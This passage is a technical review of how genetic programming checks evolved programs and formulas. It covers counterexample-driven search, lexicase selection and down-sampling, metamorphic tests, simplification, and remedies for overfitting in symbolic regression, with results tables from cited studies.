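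Lower thresholds added many more tests, but some were redundant. In the task of finding the largest of four numbers, for example, the inputs (2, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1, 1) both test whether a program can return the first number when it is the largest. The researchers suspect that such duplicates reduce the influence of the more useful tests. Checking a program took between 0.03 and 0.35 seconds on average, depending on the settings, although some checks took up to 30 seconds.

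On the text tasks, such as extracting someone's initials from a full name, average success rates ranged from 54% to 82% depending on the settings. These tasks had no comparison with random tests because a random string would almost never be a valid name or phone number.

### Comparison with exact methods

Exact synthesis methods, which search for programs systematically, can also produce programs with proofs. Błądek and colleagues compared their evolutionary method with two of these, EUSolver and CVC4. Both solved all the whole-number tasks. EUSolver took 0.4 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most, and CVC4 took less than a hundredth of a second. Evolution was far slower and less reliable on these tasks.

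On the 13 text tasks, however, evolution did better than CVC4, which solved only 2. EUSolver couldn't accept this kind of specification. A comparison with one exact method on 13 small tasks doesn't show that evolution is better on text in general.

The evolved programs were also often shorter. To count how many of two numbers are positive, one evolved program adds 1 for each positive number. EUSolver's program has separate branches for neither, both and exactly one, and CVC4's is longer still. As the number of inputs increased, the exact methods' programs grew almost exponentially in length, while the evolved programs grew closer to linearly. However, the researchers simplified the evolved programs with Z3 before comparing lengths, which may have favoured those programs. The short counting program was the best from many runs, and the average evolved program for that task was rather large.

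These comparisons used the solvers available at the time. Błądek and Krawiec later extended the method to evolve formulas using both formal constraints and data, and another extension splits some problems into parts and solves them separately.

### Counterexamples without a specification

Many programs are too complex for this kind of checking. If a language allows unrestricted loops and memory, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it meets a given specification, although people can still prove particular programs correct. Users also often have examples of what they want but no formal specification.

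*Generational Computation Reduction in Informal Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming* (Helmuth, Pantridge and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to this situation. The user supplies 100 to 250 examples with correct answers, and the search starts with ten of them as active tests. When a program passes all the active tests, the computer runs it on the remaining examples. If the program fails any, the search adds one of the examples it failed to the active tests. If it passes them all, the search stops, and the program counts as a success only if it also passes a separate held-out set.

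The experiments covered 12 programming problems, such as counting syllables and calculating a Scrabble score, with 100 runs on each. All the methods had the same limit on program executions, so those that used fewer tests per program could run for more generations. The totals below count successes across all 12 problems.

| Cases used for scoring | Successes in 1,200 runs |
|---|---|
| All supplied examples | 774 |
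| Ten fixed examples | 315 |
| Ten examples, adding failures of programs that pass all active tests | 730 |
| The same, also adding a failure after any 50 generations without a new case | 849 |
| About ten random examples, redrawn every generation | 913 |

The basic method often found solutions earlier than ordinary GP, but it was significantly worse on four problems and better on only one. In many runs, no program passed all the active tests, so the search received no new tests. Adding a test that the best program failed after every 50 generations without a new test solved this. That version was significantly better than using all the examples on five problems, and never significantly worse.

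The version that regularly added examples did significantly better on every problem than the version with ten fixed examples. On the task of comparing string lengths and answering yes or no, none of the 100 runs with fixed examples succeeded.

It is less clear that the added cases need to be counterexamples. The method in the last row of the table uses random examples and had the most successes overall. But much of its lead came from one problem, where it succeeded 72 times against 32, and its results came from an earlier study. Helmuth and colleagues judged the two methods competitive, with significant differences on only three problems. They left open whether adding random examples every 50 generations would work as well as adding failures.

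The informal method cannot offer the same guarantee as a solver, because it checks a program only on the examples that the user supplied, whereas a solver searches all allowed inputs for a failure. If a faulty program passes all of those examples, the search accepts it. Passing the held-out set is better evidence, but it can't rule out a rare failure.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that returns a list of zeros satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Sorting networks avoid this problem because comparators can only rearrange the values they receive.

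The text tasks show how easily a specification can leave something out. One task began as a few examples of turning a full name into a title and first name, such as "Dr. Nancy". Błądek and colleagues wrote the simplest specification that fitted the examples, which takes the first word of the name as the first name. A program that meets it will turn "Mary Ann Smith" into "Dr. Mary", and the proof will still be valid even if the user would have wanted "Dr. Mary Ann".

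A program can also fail because a real computer differs from the mathematical description. The solver in these experiments treated whole numbers as having no upper limit. Under that assumption, a program that adds two numbers can be correct but still give the wrong answer on a machine with 32-bit integers, where two billion plus two billion is too large to store.

For other tasks, nobody can write a useful specification. A formula that predicts next month's sales has to match figures that don't exist yet, and no solver can derive them from the formula. A robot controller has to work on ground that its designers can describe only approximately. A solver might still prove a narrower property, such as that the sales formula never predicts negative sales, but the formula's accuracy has to be tested on new data.

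## Synthesised programs on held-out cases

The standard experiment on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs) starts from examples instead of a formal specification. GP evolves programs until one gets every example right, and the researcher then runs that program on a large held-out set.

Much of this work uses 29 problems from introductory programming courses, which Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector published as a collection in 2015. Typical tasks are counting the odd numbers in a list or turning an exam score into a grade. Researchers often supply up to 200 examples as fitness cases. They generate most of the fitness and held-out cases at random in the same way, so these experiments test whether programs generalise but provide little evidence about whether they transfer.

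### The generalisation rate

Sobania, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *MTGP*, measure both the percentage of runs that find a program passing every fitness case and the percentage whose best program passes every held-out case. The generalisation rate is the second percentage divided by the first. If 80 out of 100 runs find a program that passes the fitness cases, and 60 of those programs also pass the held-out cases, the rate is 75%.

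This measure is strict, because a program that gets 999 of 1,000 held-out cases right counts as a failure. A low success rate therefore doesn't mean that the programs get most cases wrong. Passing a larger held-out set supports a tighter limit on a program's true error. Under the sample-size bound, at the 99% confidence level, that limit is about 0.5% for a program that passes 1,000 cases and about 4.5% for one that passes 100.

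Comparing the rates of different methods can be misleading. *Iterative Genetic Improvement* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2022) compared six search methods on 200 list-processing tasks. The paper's own method keeps one current program and evolves small sets of edits to it, much as other researchers evolve patches to repair software. When no edit helps, it replaces part of the program at random and continues. Yuan and Banzhaf tested two versions, which search for edits differently. Each method had one run of up to an hour on each task, with 100 examples as fitness cases. They then tested the successful programs on 100 new examples.

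| Method | Tasks solved | Programs that passed the held-out cases | Generalisation rate | Average program size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative improvement, beam search | 141 | 133 | 94% | 12.1 |
| Iterative improvement, linear GP | 136 | 122 | 90% | 12.3 |
| Hill climbing | 80 | 68 | 85% | 10.4 |
| Plain GP | 65 | 57 | 88% | 16.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 62 | 51 | 82% | 22.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 24 | 23 | 96% | 12.8 |

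Plain GP's rate was 88% and the best new method's was 94%, but each method solved a different set of tasks. The method that solved the fewest tasks, 24, had the highest rate, and Yuan and Banzhaf point out that those tasks were relatively easy. The gap between 88% and 94% could also be due to chance, since each method had only eight failures.

A fairer comparison uses all 200 tasks. The new method that did best produced a program that passed the held-out cases on 133 of them, compared with 57 for plain GP. This is strong evidence that it solves more tasks. Showing that its solutions are also more reliable would require comparing the two methods on tasks that both solved.

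### The number of fitness cases

Sobania and colleagues varied the number of fitness cases on three problems from the 2015 collection. A program for Count Odds must count the odd values in a list. A program for Grade takes four thresholds and an exam score and must output the letter grade. A program for Small or Large must output "small" if a number is below 1,000, "large" if it is 2,000 or more, and a blank otherwise.

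The runs used grammar-guided GP, in which a formal grammar limits the search to valid programs. Each had 1,000 programs per generation and lasted up to 300 generations. The table shows how many runs out of 100 passed all 1,000 held-out cases, how many passed all the fitness cases, and the resulting generalisation rate.

| Fitness cases | Count Odds | Grade | Small or Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 / 43 = 65% | 4 / 83 = 5% | 2 / 94 = 2% |
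| 50 | 46 / 59 = 78% | 12 / 86 = 14% | 11 / 79 = 14% |
| 100 | 64 / 70 = 91% | 23 / 81 = 28% | 35 / 91 = 38% |
| 200 | 81 / 83 = 98% | 45 / 93 = 48% | 43 / 89 = 48% |

On the Small or Large problem, 94 runs with 25 training cases found a program with a perfect training score, but only two of those programs passed the held-out cases. With 200 training cases, 48% of the programs with perfect training scores passed.

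A likely reason is that the thresholds have to be exact. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over 10,000 numbers, and a program switches from "small" to blank at 990 instead of 1,000. It would be wrong on only one input in 1,000, so it would pass 25 random cases about 98% of the time and 200 about 82% of the time. Adding a few cases close to each threshold would expose the fault with much less computation than adding hundreds of random ones. Count Odds has no such thresholds, and a program that identifies odd numbers incorrectly will probably fail on many lists.

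More cases can also help the search itself. On Count Odds, the number of runs that found a perfect program rose from 43 with 25 cases to 83 with 200, even though a larger set is harder to pass.

Other experiments found a smaller effect. Schweim, Sobania and Rothlauf (2022) studied the number of cases on three different problems: comparing string lengths, finding a median and finding the smallest number. According to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), they found that the number of cases affects performance, but only minimally on many problems. The two sets of results are compatible because the number of cases needed depends on how rarely the typical wrong program fails, so no single number, such as 200, will be enough for every problem.

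### Lexicase selection by hand

Most of these experiments use lexicase selection to choose parents, the same case-by-case filter used in the counterexample experiments. Suppose the task is Small or Large, the fitness cases are 500, 700, 1,500 and 2,500, and the population contains three programs.

| Program | 500 | 700 | 1,500 | 2,500 | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "small" below 1,000, otherwise blank | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 3 |
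| B: always "small" | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 2 |
| C: always "large" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |

To choose a parent, the computer shuffles the cases. Suppose the order is 700, then 2,500, then 500, then 1,500. The first case eliminates C, because A and B do better on it. A and B both fail the second case and both pass the third, so both stay. The fourth eliminates B, and A becomes the parent. The computer then shuffles the cases again to choose the next parent.

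If 2,500 comes first, which has a 25% chance of happening, C immediately becomes the parent. Otherwise, A becomes the parent. B has no chance, because A passes every case that B passes and one more.

Selection by total score would rank B above C, even though C is the more useful partner for A. C contains the "large" output that A lacks, so combining the two could produce a correct program. *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection* (Geiger, Schweim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 299 papers and attributes much of the method's success to these specialists, which do well on difficult cases despite a poor average. It also reports that lexicase selection keeps populations more diverse.

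### When lexicase selection overfits

Lexicase selection often chooses a parent using only a few cases. Geiger and colleagues say this can harm generalisation and confirm that evolved programs sometimes do poorly on unseen cases.

The problem is most serious when outputs can take only a few values, such as true or false, because a program is much more likely to pass such cases by luck. If each case had 100 equally likely answers, a program that guesses would have only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of getting ten right. Lexicase selection can also reward a program for a special rule that solves one difficult case, even if the rule is useless elsewhere. On one problem with few possible outputs, it produced longer programs with more branches and loops than selection by total score did.

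One remedy is to filter programs by their average results on small batches of cases. With batches of two, A would win every time in the example above, because C's single success could no longer outweigh its failures. Sobania and Rothlauf (2022), in *Program Synthesis with Genetic Programming*, studied how batch size affects synthesised programs. The 2026 survey concludes that batches improve generalisation in program synthesis and recommends them where overfitting is a concern. But the example shows a possible drawback, since the search would lose C and its "large" output.

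### Down-sampling

Down-sampled lexicase selection scores each generation on a new random subset of the fitness cases. If the subset contains a tenth of the cases, the search can score ten times as many programs with the same number of program runs. A long search will still use most of the full set.

In the example, three of the six possible pairs of cases leave out 2,500. In generations that use one of those three pairs, C cannot become a parent and may disappear from the population. B, which had no chance of becoming a parent before, now has about a 17% chance on average, because some pairs leave out the case that separates it from A.

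Despite this drawback, down-sampling usually finds more solutions for the same amount of computation. Possible explanations include that the search runs for more generations, gets stuck less often because the cases change, or overfits less. *Problem-solving benefits of down-sampled lexicase selection* (2021) tested hypotheses of this kind, found evidence against three, and concluded that the main benefit comes from examining more programs, each less thoroughly. Schweim and colleagues also recommended down-sampling for grammar-guided GP and found that it often evolved smaller programs.

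Geiger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the source of the benefit. They add that the gains hold for a wide range of subset sizes, as long as the subsets are not extremely large or small. Down-sampling should therefore help more runs find a program, but there is less reason to expect it to raise the generalisation rate.

A newer version chooses the subset by comparing how the population performs on different cases. In the example, 500 and 700 separate the three programs in the same way, so using both would add no information. Choosing the two most different cases would always include 2,500, so C could still be selected. The survey reports that this version does better than random subsets in program synthesis. To save computation, the newer version compares cases using only part of the population and updates the comparison every few generations.

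These conclusions support the older findings but rest on a narrow range of tests. Geiger and colleagues say that most studies evaluate a new method in a single domain on a limited set of benchmarks, and they call for a common framework for comparing methods.

### Six ways of choosing cases

New random cases are only one alternative to a fixed set. Panait and Luke (2003), in *Methods for Evolving Robust Programs*, compared six ways of choosing cases on four tasks, with 50 runs for each combination:

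- a fixed random set for the whole run
- a new random set for each generation
- a new random set for each program
- new random cases in each generation, with more weight on those that most programs fail
- coevolved sets of cases, which score highly when the best program fails them
- coevolved single cases, weighted in the same way as the random ones

Panait and Luke evolved programs for four tasks: fitting a formula, selecting one of eight bits using a three-bit address, guiding an artificial ant from any starting position, and deciding whether four bits contain an even number of ones. They used small sets of fitness cases and ran each search for 500 generations. They used a validation set to choose the best program from each run, then scored that program on a held-out set.

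| Task | Fitness cases per program | Lowest average error | Highest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 20 | Coevolved sets | Coevolved, weighted cases |
| Bit selection | 16 of 2,048 | New cases for each program | Coevolved sets |
| Artificial ant | 10 of 4,096 | Coevolved sets | Fixed set |
| Even number of ones | 8 of 16 | Coevolved, weighted cases | Coevolved sets |

Coevolved sets of cases had the lowest error on two tasks and the highest on the other two. The fixed set was never among the best methods, and Panait and Luke advised against it as a first choice. All their sets were small, so the result doesn't show that a fixed set of several hundred cases would be a poor choice.

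For the three tasks with a finite number of inputs, Panait and Luke also ran the final programs on every input. The methods ranked almost the same as on the random held-out cases, so those cases had been a good measure of average performance. On the ant task, however, programs evolved with a fixed set or with either kind of new random set did significantly worse on the held-out set than on the validation set.

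### Metamorphic tests

Adding fitness cases takes a lot of work if someone has to find each correct answer by hand. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking how a program's outputs relate to each other. For example, raising a student's exam score should never lead to a worse grade. The computer can run the program on a random score and then on a higher one. If the grade gets worse, the program must be wrong, even though nobody has supplied the correct grade for either score.

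Sobania and colleagues wrote two such relations for each of their three problems. For Count Odds, adding even numbers to the list must leave the answer unchanged, and adding odd numbers must increase it. For Small or Large, increasing the number must never move the label towards "small", and decreasing it must never move the label towards "large". Lexicase selection can treat each check as another case to pass or fail.

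The researchers replaced some of the usual 200 labelled cases with metamorphic tests, so a run with 25 labelled cases, for example, also had 175 metamorphic tests. The baseline below is ordinary GP using the same labelled cases and no metamorphic tests.

| Problem | Labelled cases | Generalisation rate, ordinary GP | Generalisation rate, with metamorphic tests | Runs passing held-out cases, ordinary GP | Runs passing held-out cases, with metamorphic tests |
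|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Odds | 25 | 65% | 63% | 28 | 20 |
| Count Odds | 50 | 78% | 81% | 46 | 35 |
| Count Odds | 100 | 91% | 97% | 64 | 59 |
| Grade | 25 | 5% | 19% | 4 | 14 |
| Grade | 50 | 14% | 20% | 12 | 15 |
| Grade | 100 | 28% | 39% | 23 | 33 |
| Small or Large | 25 | 2% | 12% | 2 | 7 |
| Small or Large | 50 | 14% | 32% | 11 | 25 |
| Small or Large | 100 | 38% | 34% | 35 | 29 |

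Metamorphic tests raised the generalisation rate in seven of the nine comparisons. Some differences are small enough to be due to chance, such as 14% against 20% on Grade, but the gains with 25 labelled cases on Grade and 50 on Small or Large are harder to explain by chance.

The number of runs that ended with a program passing the held-out cases increased in only five of the nine comparisons. Across all nine, it rose from 225 to 237 out of 900, while the number of runs that returned a program with a perfect fitness score fell from 686 to 591. The higher rates therefore came mostly from returning fewer wrong programs. That is still useful, because a user can repeat a run that finds nothing but gets no warning when a program with a perfect score is wrong.

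Adding 800 metamorphic tests to the full set of 200 labelled cases also helped. The rate rose from 98% to 100% on Count Odds and from 48% to 62% on each of the other two problems.

Some faulty programs satisfy both relations and can be detected only with labelled cases. One example is a program for Small or Large that uses thresholds of 990 and 1,990, which satisfies the relations because its labels still change in the right order. Another is a program that always returns "small".

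Unlabelled inputs can also help to predict whether a program will generalise. Sobania and Rothlauf (2021), in *A generalizability measure for program synthesis with genetic programming*, continue the search after it finds a program that passes every fitness case, to collect others that do the same. They then run all of these programs on extra random inputs and find the largest group with identical outputs. If 80 programs out of 100 agree, the chance that a program generalises should be high. They report accurate predictions on several standard problems. The method relies on wrong programs disagreeing with each other, so it could overestimate the chance of generalisation if most of them share the same mistake.

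### Simplifying programs after evolution

Evolved programs often contain code that does not affect their fitness. *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues, 2017) tested whether removing this code helps on unseen cases. The programs were written in Push, a language for GP in which instructions can appear in any order and still form a valid program.

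The procedure removes one or more random pieces of a program and runs the rest on all the fitness cases. If every result is unchanged, it keeps the shorter program; otherwise it restores the pieces. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as much computation as ten generations of 1,000 programs.

Suppose a program for Small or Large is correct except for an extra rule that returns "small" for 1,737. If 1,737 is not a fitness case, simplification can remove the rule without changing any fitness result, and the program is then correct on every input. Simplification can also make a correct program wrong. If no fitness case lies between 1,000 and 1,999, it may remove the rule that returns a blank for those numbers.

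Helmuth and colleagues simplified about 900 programs for 24 problems, all of which had passed all their fitness cases. They ran each of five versions of the procedure 100 times on every program. The versions differ mainly in what they remove and whether they can put pieces back later. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

| Before simplification | Passed held-out cases afterwards | Failed held-out cases afterwards |
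|---|---|---|
| Passed held-out cases | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed held-out cases | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Overall, the share of programs that passed the held-out cases rose from 65% to 76% after simplification. About a third of the simplifications of failing programs produced a passing program, while only 1.3% of the simplifications of passing programs made them fail. The biggest improvement was about 25 percentage points, on the Median problem. Only Double Letters got worse, because simplification often made one of its six programs fail.

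The almost 450,000 results in the table come from only about 900 programs, and the problems that GP solved most often have the most influence on the total. Even so, the improvement was widespread, and all five versions ranked significantly higher than leaving the programs unchanged. Helmuth and colleagues recommend simplifying every Push program at the end of a run.

### Do shorter programs generalise better?

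Among programs that had failed the held-out cases, those that simplification shrank to a size below about 25 were much more likely to pass afterwards. Helmuth and colleagues describe this as "a correlation, if not causation", so the programs' shorter length may not be why they did better.

The correlation may partly reflect problem difficulty. The researchers combined the results for all 24 problems, and the five with the worst generalisation were among those with the longest simplified programs. A hard problem may need a long program and also be hard to generalise on. In that case, short programs would do better on average even if length itself had no effect.

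Shortening a program can't affect generalisation if its output stays the same for every input, as when x + 0 is replaced with x. Simplifying Push programs helps because it can remove faulty code that the fitness cases didn't require, and so change the programs' behaviour on unseen inputs. Comparing each program with its simplified version gives good evidence that simplification works, but not that the shorter length causes the benefit.

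The shortest program may not always be the best. Of the five versions of the procedure, the one that produced the smallest programs on average had the worst average rank for generalisation, although the differences in generalisation between the versions were not statistically significant.

In Yuan and Banzhaf's results, the method with the smallest programs didn't generalise best either. Hill climbing had the smallest programs, averaging 10.4 nodes, and a generalisation rate of 85%. The best version of iterative improvement averaged 12.1 nodes and reached 94%. These averages come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show whether program size affects generalisation.

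Earlier evidence on whether favouring short programs during the search improves generalisation is also mixed. Panait and Luke cite work by Kinnear in which it made programs more general, and work by Cavaretta and Chellapilla in which it made them less general. In the experiments by Gagné and colleagues, it made little difference.

Program size can still help to choose between programs with perfect scores when no labelled cases are left to test them. In experiments with lexicase selection and grammar-guided GP, continuing the search after the first perfect program and then choosing the smallest perfect program improved generalisation. Yuan and Banzhaf suggest the same approach for their method, which stopped at the first solution in all their experiments.

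## Evolved formulas on new data

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits numerical data. It searches for both the form of the formula and its constants, whereas ordinary regression finds only the constants in a fixed form, such as a and b in y = ax + b. A close answer is often good enough for such data, while a synthesised program either passes or fails each case.

In GP, a formula's fitness is usually its mean squared error, the average squared difference between its outputs and the data. Researchers then calculate the error on new points. To compare results across data sets, they often use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average.

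New points can lie within the range of the samples (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) reports the error for each separately. Interpolation usually tests whether a formula generalises, and extrapolation tests whether it transfers.

### A formula that fits every sample

Suppose the correct relation is y = x, and the data are four exact samples at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The following formula also fits all four:

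x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)/(x − 2.5)

At each sample, one of the first four brackets is zero, so the extra term is also zero. The table compares this formula with a version that leaves out the division by x − 2.5.

| Input | Correct value | With the division | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Same as input | Correct | Correct |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.44 | 0.56 |
| 2.51 | 2.51 | 58.7 | 3.07 |
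| 8 | 8 | 160.7 | 848 |

The formula fails between the samples because its divisor approaches zero near x = 2.5. Without the division, the error never exceeds 1 between the first and last samples, but the extra term grows like the fourth power of x and reaches 840 at x = 8.

A held-out set can miss the first fault. A random point between 1 and 4 has about a 4% chance of landing where the error is above 10, so a set of 20 random points would miss that region entirely almost half the time. The mean squared error over the whole range is infinite, but the error measured on a finite set of points will almost certainly be finite.

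### Limiting extreme outputs

Many GP systems use a "protected" division that returns a fixed value when the divisor is too small. The version that Gagné and colleagues used returns 1 for any divisor below 0.001. This avoids division by zero but would not change the result at 2.51, where the divisor is 0.01.

The analytic quotient replaces a/b with a/√(1 + b²), so the divisor is never less than 1. In the example, this removes the spike by lowering the output at x = 2.51 to 3.07, but the formula still extrapolates badly because of the high power, giving about 158 at x = 8.

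Interval arithmetic can detect the spike without testing any points. If x lies between 1 and 4, then x − 2.5 lies between −1.5 and 1.5. That interval includes zero, so the search can reject the formula. According to *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (Nomura, Hamano and Ono, 2026), Keijzer showed in 2003 that this check can make symbolic regression substantially more robust.

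A simpler precaution is to keep every prediction between the smallest and largest values in the training data. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this significantly improved results on 7 of 58 data sets and worsened none. Limiting predictions this way suits interpolation better than extrapolation. In the example, it would change the prediction at x = 8 from 160.7 to 4, which is much closer but still only half the correct value.

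Extreme outputs are also a danger when a search builds a formula by adding random pieces. *Unsure When to Stop?* (Gonçalves, Silva and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that repeatedly adds a multiple of the difference between two random formulas. The method overfits considerably when the random formulas' outputs have no limit. Keeping those outputs between 0 and 1 limits how far each addition can change any prediction, on new data as well as old.

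Many small additions can still add up, so Gonçalves and colleagues also studied when to stop the search. One of their rules measures what share of the changes that reduce the average training error also make the errors more even across cases. The search stops when that share falls below a threshold. On three pharmaceutical datasets, the stopping rules gave competitive results on new cases and kept GP runs to ten seconds or less on average.

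### Bloat and overfitting

Bloat is growth in a program's size without a significant gain in fitness. It slows the search and uses memory, but it doesn't necessarily affect predictions.

Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, compared four ways of controlling bloat. They judged the methods by average fitness and average tree size, neither of which measures error on new points. Vanneschi, Castelli and Silva (2010), in *Measuring bloat, overfitting and functional complexity in genetic programming*, cite earlier work showing that removing either bloat or overfitting doesn't necessarily remove the other.

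Formulas of the same size can behave very differently. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x₁ × x₂ and sin(sin(x)), which both have three nodes. The same group's 2024 paper compared two sets of inputs for a model of diabetes data, one containing every sum of three variables and the other every product of three variables. The two sets had the same number of formulas, all of the same size. The products fitted the training data better, but the sums did better on the test data.

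### Validation sets and random sampling

Gagné and colleagues also tested combining a validation set with a preference for smaller trees. The evolved formulas classified each case by the sign of their output. The combination changed held-out error by less than one percentage point on all six data sets. On the breast-cancer data, the average tree shrank from 83 nodes to 6.5. Computation fell by 45% to 85%, and held-out error varied less between runs on four of the six sets.

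Random sampling changes the fitness cases during the search to prevent overfitting. In the most extreme version, each generation uses a single random case, so a formula can't survive for long by fitting one set of cases. The search must still choose a final formula, using either all the training data or a separate validation set.

*Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (Žegklitz and Pošík, 2015) compared these options on six data sets, two for regression and four for classification, with 96 runs of each method. Standard GP, which used all the training data throughout, was best or tied for best on every data set, although earlier studies had found that sampling a single case worked well. Adding a validation set to a sampling method helped significantly in only one comparison.

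The regression results show why reducing overfitting isn't enough for a formula to work well on new data. On forest fire data, standard GP had a median error of 0.000 in training and 2.134 in testing, a clear sign of overfitting. Single-case sampling had a median training error of 5.082, but its test error was also higher, at 6.980.

The other regression task was to predict the sum of the squares of 30 variables, with random noise added. Every method had a median test error between 5.1 and 5.3. If these are root-mean-square errors, as their size suggests, always predicting the average would score about 5.05. In that case the methods learned almost nothing, and the task is of little use for comparing how well they prevent overfitting.

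These results are compatible with the benefits of down-sampling in program synthesis, where searches used the saved computation to score more programs. Žegklitz and Pošík instead gave every method the same 200 generations of 500 formulas. In all their comparisons, sampling subsets of random size did at least as well as sampling single cases, which suggests one case per generation provides too little information.

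### Penalising complexity and sharpness

Other remedies measure a formula's flexibility instead of its length. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a set of yes-or-no rules is the largest number of points to which the rules can assign every possible combination of answers. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of formulas can match random noise on the available data. A high value of either measure makes a good fit weaker evidence of a real pattern. Chen, Zhang and Xue built an estimate of VC dimension into GP in 2018, and later work did the same with Rademacher complexity.

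Sharpness measures how much small disturbances to a formula's calculation raise its error. The 2024 method multiplies the output of each part of a formula by a random factor with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. It does this ten times, records the largest increase in squared error on each training case, and averages those increases across cases. Selection then favours candidates with low error and low sharpness.

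Zhang and colleagues compared several penalties on 58 real data sets, usually with only 100 training cases. Each candidate was a set of up to ten formulas, and a linear model combined their outputs. The table compares each penalty with standard GP.

| Penalty | Better on test data | No significant difference | Worse on test data | Worse on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 36 | 16 | 6 | 54 |
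| Formula size | 24 | 26 | 8 | 55 |
| Size and extreme outputs | 24 | 21 | 13 | 58 |
| Rademacher complexity | 15 | 10 | 33 | 58 |
| Extreme outputs | 10 | 27 | 21 | 53 |

Every penalty made the fit to the training data worse on almost all the data sets, but the effect on test data varied widely. The Rademacher penalty was so strong that the formulas often failed to fit the real pattern. The sharpness penalty did better than the size penalty on 32 data sets and worse on 3, although it produced larger formulas on 41. It also took about three times as long to run as standard GP.

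Standard GP overfitted even though its fitness score used cross-validation, in which the linear model predicts each training case after being fitted to the others. The formulas had evolved using all the training cases, so those predictions weren't an independent test.

The poor result for Rademacher complexity calls for some caution, because the experiment used a simplified estimate and a final candidate chosen to balance error against the penalty. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work often used the candidate with the lowest training error instead, which gives the penalty less influence. The comparison didn't include VC dimension.

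The group's 2026 method checks how a formula behaves between samples. It mixes two nearby inputs and compares the formula's output for the mixed input with the same mix of its outputs for the two inputs. In the earlier example, mixing 40% of x = 2 with 60% of x = 3 gives x = 2.6. Mixing the two outputs in the same way also gives 2.6, but the formula with the division gives 7.98 at that point, so it receives a large penalty.

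This also penalises real curves, so the method adjusts the penalty to the estimated noise in the data. It also checks for mixtures that don't resemble real cases. Zhang and colleagues report that the method compares well with other complexity measures on 58 data sets.

### The dispute over capacity

Classical learning theory favours limits on capacity, the range of patterns that a set of models can fit. Nomura and colleagues apply this reasoning to formulas with adjustable constants. For m training cases and formulas of at most s nodes, their theorem says that the error on new data is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than the training error plus:

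C₁RG√(s/m) + C₂B√(ln|T|/m) + C₃√(ln(1/δ)/m)

Here |T| is the number of allowed formula structures, R limits the size of the constants, and B is the largest output allowed. G is the most an output can change per unit change in the constants. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed numbers. The middle term resembles the earlier sample-size bound, which counted programs. The first term is needed because constants can take infinitely many values.

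For example, exp(exp(cx)) is short but very sensitive to c. At x = 2, raising c from 1 to 1.1 increases its output from about 1,600 to 8,300, while the output of sin(cx) changes only from 0.91 to 0.81. The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier formula that divides by x − 2.5, because its outputs are unbounded.

Large neural networks seem to challenge this approach. They often have more parameters than training cases, as well as high VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, yet many generalise well. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that traditional capacity measures may be too restrictive for GP.

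The success of large networks doesn't refute the theory, because the bound is only an upper limit. High capacity allows overfitting but doesn't guarantee it. Nomura and colleagues describe their bound as conservative because it allows for the worst formula in the set. The dispute is over whether capacity is a useful guide for choosing between formulas.

The GP experiments partly support both sides. Penalising size helped on three times as many data sets as it harmed, so limiting capacity can be worthwhile. Penalising sharpness did better while allowing larger formulas, so size was not the best guide to generalisation. However, each candidate contained at most ten formulas, and the experiments didn't test whether formulas with far more constants than training cases can generalise as large neural networks do.

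The two approaches also overlap, because the term G in the bound already measures sensitivity. Nomura and colleagues suggest replacing its worst-case value with one measured on data, which would bring the theory closer to sharpness.

### Finding the true formula

A low error on new points doesn't prove that the search found the formula that generated the data. Testing this requires problems whose formula is known. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts only 130 such problems among the 252 in SRBench, a widely used benchmark. For the rest, researchers have to rely on prediction error.

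Recognising a correct formula can also be difficult. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025), the evolutionary system PySR returned exp(1.2x₃) + sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) for one problem. Another method returned 0.999exp(1.2x₃) − sin(x₀ + x₁x₂ + 9.42). The two formulas are the same apart from rounding, because 9.42 is almost exactly 3π and adding 3π to the argument of a sine reverses its sign.

*ERBench* (2026) therefore compares formulas numerically at 1,000 random points as well as symbolically, and counts them as matching if they differ only by a constant offset or scaling factor. It also gives partial credit based on how many parts of the true formula appear in the answer.

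Scoring rules can have a large effect on the results. *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (Martinek, 2025) used lists of acceptable answers and stopped each search once it found one. The evolutionary package SymbolicRegression.jl recovered 44.7% of the formulas under this method, compared with 26.7% in an earlier study of the same problems. Another package, TiSR, recovered 69.4%. The two SymbolicRegression.jl figures come from separate studies, so the scoring rules may not explain the whole difference.

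Extrapolation is another check. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* tests formulas on 10,000 points beyond the sampled range, up to twice the original limits. *Complex Equation Learner* treats low error outside the range as a practical sign that a method has found the true formula. Low error there is stronger evidence than a good fit within the range, although two different formulas can still agree throughout the region tested.

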